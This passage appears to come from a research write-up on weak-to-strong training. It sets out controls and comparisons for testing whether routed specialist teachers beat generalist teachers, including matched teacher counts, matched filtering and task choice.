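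Experiments need a separate control for the number of teachers. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), a student that learned from a combination of weak models did better than one that learned from a single weak model. The combination performed about as well as a strong student trained on weak labels, although its models were usually about as large in total as that student. A pool of specialists should therefore be compared with an equally large pool of varied generalists.

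Filtering can also make specialists look better than they are. Suppose a student trained on one generalist's unfiltered labels scores 65%, and a student trained on filtered labels from routed specialists scores 70%. If filtering the generalist's labels raises its student to 69%, specialisation and routing add only one point. Both sides should have the same choice of filters, number of training rounds and tuning effort.

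With those conditions in place, three comparisons would separate the main effects:

| Students to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Routed specialists and one generalist with the same total training | Whether dividing the training helps |
| Routed specialists and an equally large pool of varied generalists | Whether specialists add more than extra teachers do |
| Learned routing and oracle routing among the same specialists | How much the router's mistakes cost |

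The test also needs a task on which the best single-teacher method still does worse than true labels. On world knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 0.3 points lower than it did with true labels, so even perfect routing might have no visible effect. The OLMo2 student's gap on chess was 13 points, which would leave specialists much more room to improve the score.
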